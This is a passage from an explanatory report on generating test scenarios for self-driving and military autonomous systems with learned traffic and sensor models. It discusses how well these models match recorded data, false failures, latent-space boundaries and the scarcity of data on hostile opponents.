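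| Source of the manoeuvres | Pass rate, worst type | Pass rate, best type |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 77% | 99.5% |
| Autoencoder | 74.5% | 99.5% |
| GAN | 5% | 13% |
| Transformer | Under 4% | 73% |
| Recurrent network | Under 1% | 56% |

The last three are deliberately simple versions, so their figures do not rank the types of model, and the study includes no diffusion model. The autoencoder's result is more useful. The model came close to the recordings for five of the six types of manoeuvre, but for crossings to the left the pass rate fell from 84.3% to 74.5%, mainly because of jerk. The team points out that its data contained few such crossings. A model can therefore be least reliable for the rare manoeuvres that testers most want, and the failures a search finds there may be the model's errors.

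STRIVE removes the likelihood penalty from the attacker alone, which produces more false failures but also finds some rare true ones. This is a reasonable trade if somebody examines the results. Testers can label each failure with its likelihood and review the unlikely ones by hand, which takes time but keeps cases such as the sleeping driver. If they want a failure rate instead of a list of failures, they cannot drop the likelihood, and they then depend on the model's estimates where it has the least data.

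### Boundaries in coordinates without units

An engineer can repeat a test specified as a 12 m gap and a speed of 30 km/h. A performance boundary in a latent space may instead lie where the fifth coordinate exceeds 0.8 and the ninth is negative, which a test driver cannot follow as an instruction.

Mammen and colleagues used R² to measure how well the autoencoder's coordinates predict physical quantities. R² is 1 when the predictions are exact and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average.

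| Quantity | Best single coordinate | All ten, linear formula | All ten, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position at the start | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Sideways position at the end | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Speed at the start | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Change of speed | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Duration of the lane change | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

An R² of 0.76 leaves about half of the spread in starting speed unexplained. If the overall standard deviation is 5 m/s, starting speeds among vehicles with the same value of the best coordinate still have a standard deviation of about 2.4 m/s. No single coordinate represents the duration of the lane change, which matters a great deal in a cut-in.

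The effect of changing a coordinate is almost as hard to interpret. The team made small changes to one coordinate at a time and recorded how the decoded manoeuvre changed. The responses differed between types of manoeuvre and were nonlinear, so doubling the change in a coordinate did not double the change in speed. Even a fourth-degree polynomial explained only 34% to 77% of the variation.

Testers can get round this by decoding the vectors on both sides of a boundary, measuring speeds, positions and times in the resulting scenes, and stating the boundary in those terms. The translation loses detail. The study's twelve physical quantities describe the sideways path well but reproduce only about a fifth of the variation in speed, because they are based on constant acceleration within each phase. Two manoeuvres with the same twelve values can therefore end differently. The autoencoder generates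 sideways position and speed over time but not the gap between the vehicles, which testers would have to choose themselves to complete a test.

A boundary in latent coordinates also doesn't apply to other scenes or later models. STRIVE's decoder uses the map and the recent traffic, so the same vector gives a different manoeuvre at another junction. Retraining the model generally changes what each coordinate means. Testers who want to repeat a failure later should store the decoded paths instead of the vectors.

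### Models that generate what the sensors see

The traffic models described so far all give the tested software exact positions. STRIVE assumes perfect perception, and Rempe and colleagues list attacks on detection and tracking as future work. Developers of driving software have begun to generate the sensor data as well.

In 2025 the British company Wayve described GAIA-2, a latent diffusion model that generates video for several cameras at once. Engineers specify the car's own motion, the other road users, the surroundings and the road's features, and the model generates the rest. In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers control it with driving commands, a scene layout or a written description.

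These models take two kinds of input. The specified conditions work like ordinary parameters, so a search can vary the time of day while the traffic stays the same. The starting noise determines everything the conditions leave open, such as the colour of a van or the reflections on a wet road. If the noise changes from run to run, the same conditions can give different results, as happens when weather is left unmarked in a Scenic program. Fixing the noise makes the runs repeatable but keeps those details the same.

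With these models, searches can also find failures of perception, such as missing a pedestrian against a low sun, but what they can find still depends on the recordings. Wayve's paper lists Britain, the United States and Germany as the countries whose roads GAIA-2 generates, so its videos are weak evidence about road markings elsewhere. Waymo addressed the problem by building on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a much broader range of video. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant, which a fleet of cars can hardly record in useful numbers. General video shows what an elephant looks like but contains no lidar measurements of one, so the model has to infer them, and a failure in that scene may come from an error in the inference.

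False failures are harder to recognise in images than in paths. A generated cyclist may change shape slightly between two frames, and the software may lose track of it for that reason alone. Testers can measure the effect by generating copies of recorded scenes and running the software on both versions. If the software misses 2% of cyclists in the recordings and 5% in the generated copies, more than half of the misses in generated scenes come from the generator. Testers can make this comparison only for situations that someone has recorded, so they cannot use it for the elephant.

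### Opponents who leave few records

Military testers have a more serious shortage of data than car testers do. A car fleet records millions of ordinary drivers, who don't change their habits to defeat the test. A navy may have thousands of hours of recordings of fishing boats and ferries, a few of close approaches by hostile boats, and none of the kind of attack it fears.

Some of the missing behaviour is absent because forces deliberately withhold it. The US Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms defines "wartime reserve modes" as characteristics and procedures of sensors, weapons and other equipment that help in war if the enemy does not know them beforehand, so forces avoid using them in peacetime. A model trained on peacetime records gives such behaviour a low likelihood because the opponent has hidden it. The penalty would then steer the search away from the attacks that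 the opponent has reserved for the start of a war.

Exercises supply more data, since one's own forces can play the enemy. A model trained on exercises reproduces those forces' idea of how the enemy behaves, along with their own habits and safety rules. If boats must keep 200 m apart in training, they will rarely come closer in the generated attacks.

The Pentagon prohibits validating a simulation with the data used to build it, so testers must divide records that are already scarce. With 12 recorded hostile approaches, they might train on eight and keep four for validation. A model that can reproduce only half of all such approaches would still pass all four checks one time in 16. A generator that stays close to its records is also poorly suited to producing the unfamiliar test examples that the Pentagon's AI manual requires.

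Testers can instead control the attackers and the background traffic separately, as Pal and colleagues already do. For an unmanned patrol boat, a trained model could generate the fishing boats and ferries, which are well recorded, while an evolving encoding controls the attackers under limits on their number, speed and knowledge. The likelihood score is still useful for an enemy who hides among civilians. Testers could require that the traffic model score the attackers as plausible fishing boats until they are 2 km away, then 1 km, and find the distance at which the patrol boat's software recognises them too late.
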